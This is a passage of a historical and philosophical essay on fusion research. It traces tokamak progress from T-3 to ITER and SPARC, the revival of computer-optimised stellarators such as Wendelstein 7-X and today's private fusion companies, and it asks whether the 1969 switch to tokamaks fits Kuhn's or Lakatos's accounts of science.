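Mirrors did much better. In early 1980 Livermore was building a $94 million mirror facility, due to be the largest in the world. In 1979 the Department of Energy, which had inherited the fusion programme, had chosen one more design for a serious test from what *Physics Today* called the "alternatives to tokamaks and mirrors". This was the Elmo Bumpy Torus, a chain of mirror machines joined into a ring.

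## Tokamak research after the switch and the return of the stellarator

By 1979 physicists in many countries were measuring the same quantities on tokamaks that differed mainly in size, field strength and heating. They could test a theory by building a larger machine, and they could combine everyone's results in one formula.

### The Princeton Large Torus

Harold Furth proposed the Princeton Large Torus (PLT) largely to test whether a tokamak would still hold its heat at reactor temperatures. According to *Harold Furth*, the theories of the day predicted a catastrophic drop in confinement as the ions approached those temperatures. In a cool plasma, collisions keep interrupting the trapped particles that bounce back and forth on banana-shaped paths. At reactor temperatures, collisions are so rare that these particles bounce freely, and theorists had calculated that they would then set off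 waves strong enough to drive the heat out. If the theorists were right, the Soviet finding that confinement did not worsen with temperature would hold only for fairly cool plasmas, and the hundred tokamaks would not lead to a reactor.

PLT was three times the size of earlier tokamaks and started up in late 1975. With ohmic heating alone, its ions reached only about 1 keV, too cold to test the theory. *PLT reaches high temperature* (*Physics Today*, November 1978) notes that some people briefly called the machine the "Princeton Large Turkey".

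In the autumn of 1977 the group began firing beams of fast neutral atoms into the plasma. Neutral atoms cross the magnetic field freely, lose their electrons inside the plasma, and stay trapped there, sharing their energy. At first this did little good, because radiation from metal impurities rose three- or fourfold. The main source of these impurities was the limiter, a tungsten collar that marked the plasma's edge. Tungsten atoms keep some of their electrons even in a very hot plasma, and those electrons radiate heat away. The group replaced the tungsten with water-cooled graphite, because carbon atoms lose all their electrons in the hot core and so cannot radiate in that way. Between discharges they also coated the chamber wall with fresh titanium, which trapped oxygen and kept iron out of the plasma.

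By August 1978 PLT had passed 60 million degrees, a little over 5 keV. By November its ions had reached 6.5 keV with 2.5 megawatts of beam power, and confinement had not collapsed. C. M. Braams, who headed Dutch fusion research, called this "the most striking single result" in magnetic confinement at that year's international conference.

The hot plasmas, however, had low density. Alcator, MIT's strong-field tokamak, had reached the highest product of density and confinement time, 3 × 10¹⁹ s/m³, but with ions at only 0.7 keV. No machine had combined such hot ions with such a high product. In *US Tokamak Research*, Furth (1979) was cautious about what PLT had shown. Trapped particles had clearly done less harm than the simpler models predicted, but he thought it "rather probable" that serious losses would appear if collisions became somewhat rarer. An ordinary reactor, though, did not need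 to go beyond the conditions PLT had reached. He also pointed out that the ions carried only a small part of the heat loss, so their losses could have been up to five times what collision theory predicts without anyone noticing. "The central mysteries of tokamak transport remain unresolved," he wrote. One of them was why a plasma set spinning by the beams slowed down so quickly.

### One formula for many machines

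Since theory could not predict how long a plasma would keep its heat, tokamak physicists measured it, as Artsimovich's group had done in the 1960s, and fitted a formula to the results. They assume that the confinement time is a product of machine properties, each raised to some power. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and an ordinary least-squares fit to discharges from many tokamaks then gives the powers. The best-known formula, which the physicists designing ITER settled on in 1998, is

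τ = 0.0562 × I^0.93 × B^0.15 × n^0.41 × M^0.19 × R^1.97 × ε^0.58 × κ^0.78 / P^0.69

with τ in seconds. It applies to plasmas in the high-confinement mode, or H-mode, which a group at Garching discovered in 1982 on a tokamak called ASDEX. Above a certain heating power, a thin layer at the plasma's edge suddenly becomes a much better insulator, and the confinement time roughly doubles.

| Symbol | Meaning | ITER's value | Effect on τ of doubling it |
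|---|---|---|---|
| I | plasma current, in millions of amperes | 15 | × 1.9 |
| B | main magnetic field, in tesla | 5.3 | × 1.1 |
| n | average density, in 10¹⁹ per cubic metre | 10.1 | × 1.3 |
| M | average mass of the fuel ions, in atomic units | 2.5 | × 1.1 |
| R | radius of the ring, in metres | 6.2 | × 3.9 |
| ε | plasma radius divided by ring radius | 0.32 | × 1.5 |
| κ | how far the cross-section is stretched vertically | 1.7 | × 1.7 |
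| P | heat flowing out of the plasma, in megawatts | 87 | × 0.6 |

Putting ITER's values in gives 3.6 seconds. Wurzel and Hsu list 3.7 seconds for ITER's planned performance, about seven times the figure for the best 1997 discharge in the Joint European Torus (JET) at Culham.

Because of the power term, doubling the heating cuts the confinement time by nearly 40 per cent, so the plasma holds only about 24 per cent more heat. More heating alone therefore cannot turn a small tokamak into a reactor.

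To see how the formula sets a machine's size, one has to remove the quantities a designer cannot choose freely. The plasma's stability limits the current, and for a given shape the largest safe current is proportional to B × R. The heat flowing out equals the stored heat divided by τ, and the stored heat is proportional to n × T × R³. Substituting both into the formula and solving for τ shows that, at a fixed temperature and shape, the triple product grows roughly as

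B^3.5 × R^2.7

and hardly depends on the density. ITER's designers used niobium-tin superconductors, which limited the field at the plasma's centre to a little over 5 tesla, so size was what they had left to adjust. Their 1998 design had a ring radius of 8.1 metres and a field of 5.7 tesla, and they meant it to ignite. By the rule above, its triple product would have been about two and a half times that of the present ITER. The partners found it too expensive. They settled for 6.2 metres and a gain, written Q, of 10, meaning ten times as much fusion power as the heating power supplied from outside.

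The fit reproduces most of the measured confinement times to within about 15 per cent, but ITER lies well outside the range of the data. Large tokamaks also tend to have large currents, so it is hard to separate the effects of size and current. Nobody knows yet whether the formula holds at ITER's size.

### From T-3 to the records of the 1990s

Shared work on one design quickly raised the triple product. These values are from Wurzel and Hsu's compilation, with ITER's planned figures for comparison.

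| Tokamak | Year | Central ion temperature (keV) | Confinement time (s) | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-3, Moscow | 1969 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| ST, Princeton | 1972 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| TFR, France | 1974 | 0.95 | 0.019 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| PLT, Princeton | 1976 | 1.5 | 0.04 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Alcator A, MIT | 1978 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Alcator C, MIT | 1984 | 1.5 | 0.052 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
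| JET, Britain | 1991 | 18.6 | 0.8 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| TFTR, Princeton | 1995 | 43 | 0.28 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| JT-60U, Japan | 1998 | 16.8 | 0.69 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| ITER (planned) | 2039 | 20 | 3.7 | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

The triple product rose about 40,000-fold between T-3 and the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), doubling roughly every 20 months. The American government approved TFTR for construction in 1976. No tokamak in the compilation, which runs to August 2025, has exceeded TFTR's figure.

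That figure also makes TFTR's performance look a little better than it was. Its ions were at 43 keV and its electrons at 12 keV, because powerful beams were heating the ions directly. In a power station, alpha particles would do most of the heating and give most of their energy to the electrons, so the ions could not be so much hotter than the electrons. The highest gain in a tokamak came from a JET discharge of October 1997, which had a lower triple product but produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 24 megawatts of heating, a Q of 0.67. TFTR had been the first to run long campaigns with tritium-rich fuel, starting in December 1993, and its fusion power eventually exceeded 10 megawatts.

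JET ran on deuterium and tritium again in 2021 and 2023 and released 59 and then 69 megajoules, each a record for a single experiment. The gains were only 0.33 and 0.37, but JET's physicists had designed these runs to rehearse long discharges for ITER, not to set a record for gain. The existing machines had taken the triple product about as far as their size and field allowed, and the next step required a bigger machine.

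### Heat that leaks too fast

Tokamaks confined plasma better than Bohm's law predicted, but for decades their plasmas lost heat much faster than collisions can explain, especially through the electrons. The cause is turbulence, as the sceptics of the 1960s had suspected, though it was milder than they feared.

Plasma would diffuse at roughly Bohm's rate if it churned in eddies about as wide as the machine. In a tokamak, the eddies are only a few times as wide as the circles that ions make around a field line. The diffusion rate is therefore only about ρ/a times Bohm's, where ρ is the radius of an ion's circle and a is the radius of the plasma. Physicists call this gyro-Bohm diffusion.

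At 14 keV in a field of 5 tesla, Bohm's formula gives a diffusion coefficient of 175 square metres per second, and a deuterium ion circles with a radius of about half a centimetre. In a plasma 2 metres in radius, ρ/a is about 1/380, which lowers the coefficient to a little under 0.5 square metres per second. The plasma would then lose its heat in about a second and a half, instead of four thousandths of a second under Bohm's rule. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of several, but it gives the right order of magnitude for ITER. Large machines do better than Bohm's law allows because ρ/a shrinks as the plasma gets bigger.

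Nobody has eliminated the turbulence, and designers mostly make the machine big enough to work despite it. They can also weaken it. When neighbouring layers of plasma flow at different speeds, they tear the eddies apart. This happens at the edge in H-mode, and TFTR's group spent its last years studying the same effect deeper in the plasma. However, the steep edge that H-mode creates breaks down repeatedly in bursts called edge-localised modes, which can erode the wall in a large machine.

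### Disruptions and the current

In a January 1952 paper, Spitzer had objected that a tokamak's current would not stay steady and that starting it quickly would probably set off oscillations. Both problems remain. The worst instabilities can occur at any time, not just at start-up as he expected, but he was right that a large current through a plasma is a persistent source of trouble.

In a disruption, the plasma loses its heat and then its current within a fraction of a second. Furth's theory of what he called the tearing mode explained how one begins. Because the plasma has some resistance, magnetic field lines can break and rejoin, forming magnetic islands. When islands on neighbouring surfaces grow until they overlap, the field lines wander across the plasma, and electrons carry heat along them to the wall. The cooled plasma has a high resistance, so the current collapses. This creates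 a large voltage, which can accelerate electrons to very high energies, producing the runaway electrons that Gottlieb had wrongly blamed for T-3's temperature.

A disruption in T-3, which held about 800 joules of heat, did little harm. ITER's plasma should hold around 320 megajoules, 400,000 times as much. Operators therefore keep the current, density and pressure below known limits. They also aim microwaves at growing magnetic islands to drive current there and shrink them. ITER's engineers plan to fire shattered pellets of frozen hydrogen and neon into the plasma if these measures fail. The neon spreads the heat over the whole wall as light, and the added density slows the runaway electrons. Nobody has tried this at a current close to ITER's. Research on the operating limits continues. World Nuclear News' *Latest MAST Upgrade experiments achieve milestones* (2026) reports that Britain's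 main tokamak reached its highest plasma pressure yet while overcoming instabilities.

Researchers have made more progress on steady running. A transformer alone can drive the current only for a limited time, perhaps an hour in a reactor according to *Garching shows stellarators may be good after all*, a *Physics Today* report of August 1980. The repeated heating and cooling would then fatigue the structure. Neutral beams or radio waves can take over from the transformer by pushing electrons around the ring, but they use power the plant would otherwise sell. The plasma also drives part of its own current. Where the pressure falls steeply from the centre outwards, more particles on banana orbits travel one way than the other, and collisions turn the difference into a current, called the bootstrap current. In February 2025 the French tokamak WEST held a plasma for 1,337 seconds, beating the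 1,066 seconds that China's EAST had reached a few weeks earlier. Both were far from reactor conditions, with WEST using only about 2 megawatts of heating.

### Why the early stellarators did badly

A stellarator needs no plasma current, so it avoids the worst disruptions and does not need a transformer. By 1980 some physicists thought they could explain its poor record in the 1960s. Furth told *Physics Today* that Model C had been "simply too skinny". The longer and thinner a plasma ring is, the less current it can carry before becoming unstable. Model C's ring radius was 20 times its plasma radius, so it could not carry enough current for ohmic heating to make it hot. When Princeton converted it to a tokamak and removed the helical windings, the plasma could be almost three times as thick.

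This explains Model C's low temperature better than its loss of plasma, which occurred at Bohm's rate however Princeton heated the machine. Some physicists blamed the special coils that joined Model C's curved and straight sections. Wendelstein VII-A, a later machine at Garching, had a ring just as thin as Model C's but circular, and it performed well.

Before 1980 nobody had been able to switch off the plasma current in a stellarator without losing the plasma. As the current fell, the twist of the field passed through a value at which a disturbance could grow. The Garching group solved this by raising the current in the helical coils at the same rate, which kept the twist roughly constant. With the plasma current off and neutral beams supplying the heat, the energy confinement time rose from about 5 to 20 milliseconds. *Physics Today* reported that the product of the plasma's density and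 confinement time was at least five times what tokamaks of similar size had reached, though its temperature was only 700 eV, a tenth of PLT's. Furth said physicists now had two approaches that seemed adequate and were no longer tied to the tokamak.

A deeper problem was that some of a stellarator's trapped particles still drifted outwards, on paths Furth had called super-bananas, until they left the plasma or collided. They drift for longer in a hotter plasma, and the resulting heat loss grows roughly as T^3.5. Even a fat, well-built conventional stellarator with a quiet plasma could therefore have failed at reactor temperatures.

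### What computers changed

In the early 1980s Allen Boozer, a theorist at Princeton, showed that, in suitable coordinates, a particle's average drift depends only on how the field strength varies over each magnetic surface. The coils and the plasma can therefore look very irregular, provided the field strength follows the right pattern. No one could have found such a shape by hand. The designer picks a starting shape for the plasma's outer surface, and a computer calculates the field inside and how particles drift in it. An optimisation program then adjusts the shape and repeats the calculation. A second calculation finds coils that produce the field.

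Wendelstein 7-X (W7-X), at Greifswald in Germany, is the largest machine built with this approach and has run since 2015. *A Wendelstein-7X Profile Database for Informed Transport Studies* (Ricken, 2025) describes a ring 5.5 metres in radius, with a plasma about half a metre in radius and 30 cubic metres in volume. Its 50 twisted and 20 flat superconducting coils produce a field in which trapped particles drift around the core instead of out of it. Its designers also required good magnetic surfaces, a stable plasma and good confinement of fast particles. Experiments have confirmed that losses from drifting and collisions are much lower than in earlier stellarators. Turbulence now causes most of the heat loss, as in a tokamak, and confinement is comparable to a tokamak's.

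The W7-X group studies this turbulence with Thomson scattering, the method that settled the argument over T-3. In 2018 its three lasers could measure the electron temperature up to 90 times a second, whereas the Culham team had 88 results after its first weeks of work in Moscow.

### Wendelstein 7-X against tokamaks

Wurzel and Hsu list a W7-X discharge of December 2017 with a triple product of 6.2 × 10¹⁹ keV·s/m³, 600,000 times Model C's. The tokamaks in the table below have somewhat smaller plasmas than W7-X, roughly 10 to 20 cubic metres. LHD, a Japanese stellarator that predates computer-optimised machines like W7-X, has about the same plasma volume as W7-X.

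| Machine | Type | Year | Ion temperature (keV) | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIII-D, United States | tokamak | 1997 | 18.1 | 3.7 × 10²⁰ |
| W7-X, Germany | stellarator | 2017 | 3.5 | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| LHD, Japan | stellarator | 2008 | 0.47 | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| ASDEX Upgrade, Germany | tokamak | 2016 | 8 | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| EAST, China | tokamak | 2015 | 2.1 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |

W7-X's triple product is therefore comparable to those of tokamaks of its size, though the best of them reached a value six times as high. The table is not a fair test of either design, because DIII-D's figure is a brief peak and the EAST group has concentrated on long discharges. LHD nearly matched W7-X's triple product, but its ions were too cold to fuse.

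W7-X's strength should be long discharges. In February 2023 it held a plasma for 8 minutes, during which 1.3 gigajoules passed through it, according to Xataka's *Europa vuelve a poner a prueba una de sus grandes apuestas*. In May 2025, at the end of its next campaign, it raised the energy to 1.8 gigajoules in a 6-minute discharge. It also sustained a high triple product for 43 seconds by feeding the plasma frozen hydrogen pellets. The institute that runs W7-X claimed that no tokamak had done as well for so long.

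| Machine | Date | Duration (s) | Energy put through the plasma (GJ) | Average power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W7-X | February 2023 | 480 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| WEST | February 2025 | 1,337 | about 2.6 | 2 |
| W7-X | May 2025 | 360 | 1.8 | 5 |
| W7-X (target) | autumn 2026 | over 500 | 6 | up to 12 |

WEST's plasma lasted nearly four times as long, but W7-X handled more than twice the power. Tokamaks still hold the records for both duration and peak performance, and the stellarator's advantage so far is in plasmas that fall between those two extremes. After more than a year of upgrades, W7-X began a new campaign in autumn 2026 that runs to mid-December.

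### ITER and SPARC in late 2026

ITER's assembly is going well compared with the project's past. On 25 and 26 November 2026, engineers lowered the seventh of the reactor core's nine sections into place. The section weighs 1,100 tonnes and sits as little as 48 millimetres from its neighbours. Chip's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026) reports that assembly is about six months ahead of the 2024 schedule and that the last two sections should be in place by the second quarter of 2027.

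That schedule was already a delayed one. 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* gives 2034 for the first experiments with hydrogen and deuterium, 2036 for full magnetic energy and 2039 for deuterium and tritium, four years later than the 2016 plan. Part of the delay came from repairs to cooling pipes and to the edges of the sections, which did not fit well enough to weld. ITER's plasma will fill 840 cubic metres, nearly 2,000 times T-3's volume. ITER will test the scaling formula with deuterium and tritium 70 years after the laser measurement in Moscow. It will not generate electricity.

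A private tokamak may get there first. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of MIT, is building SPARC in Massachusetts with a new kind of superconductor that tolerates much stronger fields than ITER's. SPARC's ring has a radius of only 1.85 metres, less than a third of ITER's, but its field is 12.2 tesla. By the rule derived above, the stronger field raises SPARC's triple product about 18-fold compared with ITER's and the smaller size lowers it about 26-fold, so the result is around 70 per cent of ITER's. Wurzel and Hsu's projections put it at about 84 per cent. Both estimates extrapolate to a stronger field than in nearly all the data behind the formula.

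Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to switch SPARC on in 2027 and reach a Q above 1, according to Cadena 3's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems recibe $85 millones para mejorar semiconductores de fusión*. Only the National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses fuel pellets with lasers, has done so, reaching 4.13 in April 2025. Shankland (2026) argues on the company's own blog, in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, that SPARC will be next. Investors seem to agree, since Proctor (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*, reports that the company raised $1 billion in new equity in July. If SPARC's results are good, the company plans to start building a 400-megawatt power station in Virginia immediately afterwards, also in 2027, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru*.

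### How many companies have chosen what

The Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, counted 53 private fusion companies in its 2025 survey, most of which are not building tokamaks. In 2022 Wurzel and Hsu observed that most private companies had chosen approaches that had so far performed worse than tokamaks and lasers, because they expected the power stations to be cheaper or easier for the public to accept. A sample of ten companies shows the range of approaches.

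| Company | Design | Latest result or aim |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | tokamak with a very strong field | SPARC to start in 2027 |
| Tokamak Energy | spherical tokamak, a very fat ring | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ keV·s/m³, ions at 9.6 keV (2022) |
| Hephaestus Technologies | tokamak with a reversed D-shaped plasma | Q above 1 by 2030 |
| Proxima Fusion | stellarator based on W7-X | Q above 1 in the early 2030s |
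| Thea Energy | stellarator with flat coils | power station by 2035 |
| Helical Fusion | stellarator with helical coils | leading Japanese company |
| TAE Technologies | plasma ring held mainly by its own currents | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ keV·s/m³ (2021) |
| Zap Energy | pinch steadied by flowing plasma | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ keV·s/m³ (2022) |
| Helion Energy | two plasma rings fired together and compressed | building its first power plant |
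| General Fusion | plasma crushed by a metal liner | electrons at 0.72 keV (2026) |

Three of the ten companies are building tokamaks, three are building stellarators and four are building other designs. The sample covers fewer than a fifth of the companies in the industry, so these proportions are weak evidence about the whole.

Private money is also more concentrated than the companies are. Commonwealth raised nearly 60 times as much in a single round in July 2026 as Hephaestus had raised in total by October. Hephaestus chose its shape to avoid the bursts at the plasma's edge. In its press release, *Hephaestus Exits Stealth Having Raised $17.2M to Supply Rare-Earth-Free HTS Superconductors*, the company promises a machine with net gain by 2030.

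The stellarator companies are mostly working on the coils, the hardest part of W7-X to build. Thea was started in 2022 with help from the Princeton laboratory that gave up the Model C stellarator in 1969. Its design replaces the twisted coils with 12 large flat ones and about 300 small magnets that operators can adjust one by one to correct errors in assembly. According to *300 маленьких магнитов и 12 больших* (2026), Thea has built and tested the small magnets at full size and is now testing a large coil at MIT.

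General Fusion, of Canada, is much further from a reactor. OKDIARIO's *A Canadian fusion machine just tripled its plasma temperature to 8.4 million°C* reports that the company's machine crushed a plasma with a lithium liner, more than tripling its electron temperature to 0.72 keV. The Culham team measured a higher temperature in T-3. The company says that several instruments, including one that uses Thomson scattering, gave consistent readings, and it has submitted the results for peer review.

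## Whether the switch was the adoption of a paradigm in Kuhn's sense

The companies now building stellarators and pinches are reopening a choice that most laboratories made soon after 1969. By 1975, according to Shafranov and colleagues, the tokamak had become the dominant design. The switch to the tokamak partly resembles what Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist turned historian, called the adoption of a paradigm, because a field of rival schools moved to a shared approach after one striking result. But Kuhn was mostly concerned with changes in how scientists see nature, and the physicists who switched changed their minds about which machine to build and hardly at all about how plasmas behave.

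### Kuhn's account of how a field settles

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "normal science" to mean research based on past achievements that a community accepts, for a time, as its foundation. He called such an achievement a paradigm if it impressed people enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival ways of working and left them plenty of problems to solve.

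Before a field has a paradigm, schools compete. Each builds the subject from its own foundations, chooses the facts that suit it, and writes its books as much to answer the other schools as to explain nature. Kuhn's main example is the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century. One group treated attraction and the charge produced by rubbing as basic, and repulsion as a side effect. Another treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. A third thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, which led several members to try to bottle it. Their attempts produced the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge, in the early 1740s.

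Benjamin Franklin won most of the field over to his fluid theory, chiefly by explaining the Leyden jar, although the theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. The older schools then faded as some of their members converted and the profession ignored the rest. Franklin wrote that Jean-Antoine Nollet, once the most influential electrical researcher on the Continent, had lived to see himself "the last of his Sect", apart from one pupil.

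Kuhn thought a new paradigm was at first mostly a promise of success, based on a few incomplete examples, and that normal science consisted of fulfilling that promise. He wrote that scientists extend a paradigm to new and harder cases, as judges do with an earlier court ruling, and rarely just repeat it.

Critics complained that Kuhn used the word "paradigm" too loosely, and he replied in a postscript dated 1969. The main passage, quoted in Dallas Baptist University's *Overview & Questions on Thomas Kuhn's 1969 Postscript*, separates two meanings. In the wide sense, a paradigm is all the beliefs, values and techniques that a community shares. In the narrow sense, it is a concrete solution to a puzzle, which scientists use as a model for new problems and which can replace explicit rules. Kuhn called these solutions exemplars. He also conceded that competing schools have paradigms of their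 own, and that a field matures when it acquires the kind that makes steady puzzle-solving possible.

In a field that already has a paradigm, unsolved problems pile up until the community loses confidence in it, and rival paradigms then compete to replace it. Kuhn's account of how scientists choose between rivals is the most disputed part of his work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* describes two readings. On the stronger one, supporters of rival paradigms often fail to understand each other and judge by standards that favour their own side, so argument cannot settle the matter. On the milder one, they understand each other but weigh the same considerations differently, and no neutral rule determines which weighting is right. On either reading, the new paradigm may fail to solve some problems that the old one had solved.

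In the 1960s, laboratories were pursuing stellarators, pinches, mirrors and multipoles, so fusion research had no single paradigm for T-3 to overthrow. In Kuhn's terms, it is more plausible that T-3 gave the field its first paradigm.

### What historians of fusion have argued

No historian or philosopher seems to have published a Kuhnian reading of the tokamak, though the literature is large and one may well exist. Historians of fusion have been more interested in money and institutions. Weisel (2008), in *Properties and Phenomena*, traces how American plasma physicists described their own subject. In his account, they isolated the behaviours of ionised gases experimentally and built a series of related models, and never looked for one law that would explain every plasma. He argues that during the 1970s the fusion effort and the AEC's management of it narrowed their idea of what counted as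 basic plasma physics. McCray (2010) places European fusion research within the history of technology and of European integration.

The philosophers discussed below developed their theories from other cases, such as planetary astronomy and the jet engine. Applying those theories to T-3 tests them on a new case, and Kuhn and his critics are not responsible for the details of the application.

### In favour of a Kuhnian reading

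T-3 has both features that Kuhn attributes to a paradigm. It drew researchers away from rival machines, even at Princeton, where the stellarator began. It also left almost all the work still to do. Laboratories adopted the design in 1969 for its promise, when T-3's plasma was still very far from ignition and nobody knew why its electrons lost heat as fast as they did.

Most laboratories that copied T-3 changed something, such as the field strength or the way the machine handled impurities, and so tried the idea under new conditions, much as judges apply an earlier ruling to new cases.

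An exemplar should also change how people see older problems, and T-3 apparently did. In the 1960s Princeton's physicists had looked for the cause of Model C's failure in magnetic field errors. When Harold Furth later blamed its thin ring, he was judging a stellarator by a proportion that matters most in a tokamak. Relative to the size of its ring, T-3's plasma was about three times as thick as Model C's.

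Normal science followed. Kuhn sorted its routine experiments into three kinds, and tokamak research in the 1970s supplies examples of each:

- Scientists measure the facts that the paradigm marks as important, more precisely and in more situations. Tokamak groups did this with density, temperature and energy confinement time on machine after machine.
- They compare predictions with nature, often using apparatus built for the purpose. The Princeton Large Torus (PLT) was such an apparatus, for theories of how a plasma would hold its heat near reactor temperatures.
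- They work out constants and quantitative laws. The formulas that relate confinement time to a machine's current, field and size belong here.

Kuhn also expected a new paradigm to bring a stricter definition of the field, which forces people who cannot fit their work to it to carry on alone or join another group. This fits the narrowing that Weisel describes in plasma physics, where researchers who studied space or industrial discharges lost ground in the 1970s as fusion took over more of the subject.

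### Against it

In the history of electricity, Franklin united the field by explaining the Leyden jar, and his explanation was the paradigm. The jar itself was a strange and revealing piece of apparatus. T-3 corresponds to the jar, but nobody went on to explain it as Franklin had explained the jar. Boris Kadomtsev had argued that a tokamak tends to repair its magnetic surfaces, and Lev Artsimovich found a formula for the temperature of its ions, but most of the heat escaped through the electrons. Ten years later, after a hundred tokamaks, Furth still described the central questions as mysteries. The explanation physicists eventually reached, small-scale turbulence, also applies to stellarators.

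Weisel shows that the schools also shared their theory freely from the start, even while the American programme was secret. Martin Kruskal of Princeton, the home of the stellarator, worked with James Tuck of Los Alamos on the stability of Tuck's pinch. They treated the plasma as an electrically conducting fluid, an approach the Swedish astrophysicist Hannes Alfvén had developed in the 1940s while studying sunspots. Marshall Rosenbluth analysed the Los Alamos pinch by following the paths of individual particles. While visiting Berkeley in 1954 and 1955, he and two colleagues also calculated how collisions knock particles out of the ends of a mirror machine.

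The best example is the energy principle, which four Princeton theorists presented at secret meetings in 1955 and published three years later. It tests whether a plasma in balance is stable by calculating how a slight displacement would change its total energy. If any displacement would lower the energy, the plasma is unstable, and physicists don't need to work out how the disturbance would grow. The test works for stellarators, pinches, mirrors and tokamaks, and physicists of every school used it before and after T-3.

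Kuhn exempted fields like biochemistry, which grew by dividing and recombining mature specialties, from his account of competing schools. Plasma physics is such a field, since it took its equations from electromagnetism and the theory of gases. Kuhn also noted that specialist journals and societies usually appear with a field's first paradigm, but he excluded technology, medicine and law, which exist mainly to meet an outside need. Fusion research exists to produce power, and it had a specialist journal, *Nuclear Fusion*, from 1960 and a series of international conferences from 1961, well before it had a common design.

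The biggest difficulty is the order of events. For Kuhn, shared standards come from a shared achievement, but in fusion the standards came first and allowed people to recognise the achievement. Lawson's condition dates from 1955. Everyone measured temperature on the same scale and accepted what Thomson scattering meant, because Culham had used it on ZETA, a pinch. When laser measurements found temperatures of up to 1 keV in T-3, Princeton's physicists could understand the result without a new way of looking at plasmas. The measurements showed that Mel Gottlieb had been wrong about the fast electrons, and he changed his mind, as scientists ordinarily do when they have been mistaken about a quantity.

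The field also switched without waiting for a new generation. The Princeton laboratory changed to tokamaks within about a year, under the same director, whereas Kuhn describes a paradigm as attracting most of the next generation's practitioners while older schools gradually disappear.

The older schools also survived. Livermore was still building mirror machines in 1980. At the 1968 conference in Novosibirsk, according to Shafranov and colleagues, physicists working on ZETA reported a calm state in which the plasma reverses the magnetic field at its own edge. This started a new family of machines, the reversed-field pinches, and Padua still had a large one in 2001. Stellarators in Germany and Japan had what Shafranov and colleagues call a "second life". Nobody excluded these groups from the profession. They went to the same conferences, and tokamak physicists took notice when their machines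 improved.

Researchers did disagree in the milder way that Kuhn's readers describe. Spitzer gave more weight to steady running than to temperature, and in the late 1960s many Americans gave more weight to confinement relative to Bohm's law than to either. Those who chose the tokamak also gave up the stellarator's way of running steadily. But all sides could state this trade-off in the same units. Of Kuhn's two meanings of "paradigm", the exemplar fits T-3 fairly well, as long as an exemplar can be a machine that works without an accepted explanation. The wider meaning, a field's shared beliefs and techniques, does not fit, because most of these were already in place.

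### Lakatos and the tokamak's predictions

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher who taught in London, thought that scientists could judge long-lived frameworks by a rule. He called these frameworks research programmes. Each is a series of theories with a hard core that supporters refuse to change and a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an adjustment is progressive if it also yields a novel prediction, and degenerating if it only accounts for the failure. Lakatos first counted a prediction as novel only if nobody had yet observed the phenomenon. He later also counted predictions of known phenomena, provided the adjustment was not designed to explain them. He thought scientists should drop a programme that has degenerated far enough once a progressive rival exists, but he never defined how far that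 is.

Princeton's stellarator programme fits this well up to 1969. When the small Model B machines leaked plasma, the researchers blamed the narrow tube. The explanation was respectable because it led to a prediction, that a wider tube would hold its plasma longer, which Model C then showed to be wrong.

The tokamak programme also made predictions, several of which can be checked against later machines. The comparisons with TFR below scale up T-3's confinement time of 3 milliseconds and ion temperature of 0.3 keV, and assume that TFR ran at its full current of 400,000 amperes.

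| Prediction | Made by | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| A hot ring-shaped plasma can leak at a hundredth of the Bohm rate | Kadomtsev, 1966 | T-3 managed about a tenth; JET did better than a hundredth in 1991 |
| Confinement time grows with the plasma's cross-section, the field of its current and, weakly, its density | Artsimovich's group, 1968 | The rule gives 19 to 28 milliseconds for TFR, which reached 19 |
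| Ion temperature grows as the cube root of current × main field × density × ring radius squared | Artsimovich, 1970 | The rule gives 0.7 to 1.0 keV for TFR, which reached 0.95 |
| Trapped particles will ruin confinement near reactor temperatures | Theorists, before PLT's beam experiments | PLT's confinement did not collapse |

The 1968 rule worked well for TFR. TFR's plasma had 1.8 times the cross-section of T-3's, and the field of its current was 3.5 times as strong, so the rule multiplies T-3's 3 milliseconds to about 19. The upper figure of 28 milliseconds assumes that the time also depends on the cube root of the density. The range for the ion temperature covers main fields from 2.5 to 6 tesla. Both rules are rough, and the 1970 formula assumes electrons much hotter than the ions, which is not true of very dense plasmas like those in MIT's Alcator. But each rule gave a roughly correct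 figure for a machine that did not exist when Artsimovich's group proposed the rule.

Kadomtsev's prediction took longer to confirm. For a plasma with a radius of 1 metre, an average temperature of 5 keV and a field of 3 tesla, the Bohm time is about 1.7 milliseconds. JET's confinement time of 0.8 seconds was nearly 500 times as long.

Lakatos's rule therefore rates the tokamak as progressive through the 1970s, but it does not explain why laboratories switched in 1969. By then the stellarator's prediction had failed, but the tokamak's successful predictions had not yet been confirmed, except for Kadomtsev's, which had been partly confirmed. The laboratories were responding to T-3's temperature, which the Soviet group had measured but not predicted.

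The rule also gives too much importance to theory. The tokamak's successful predictions came mostly from simple rules drawn from measurements, and the most alarming theoretical prediction failed without harming the programme. The hard core is also difficult to identify. If it was the belief that the plasma's own current should supply the twist in the magnetic field, a laboratory could adopt or abandon it by changing some coils, as Princeton did with Model C and Culham with CLEO.

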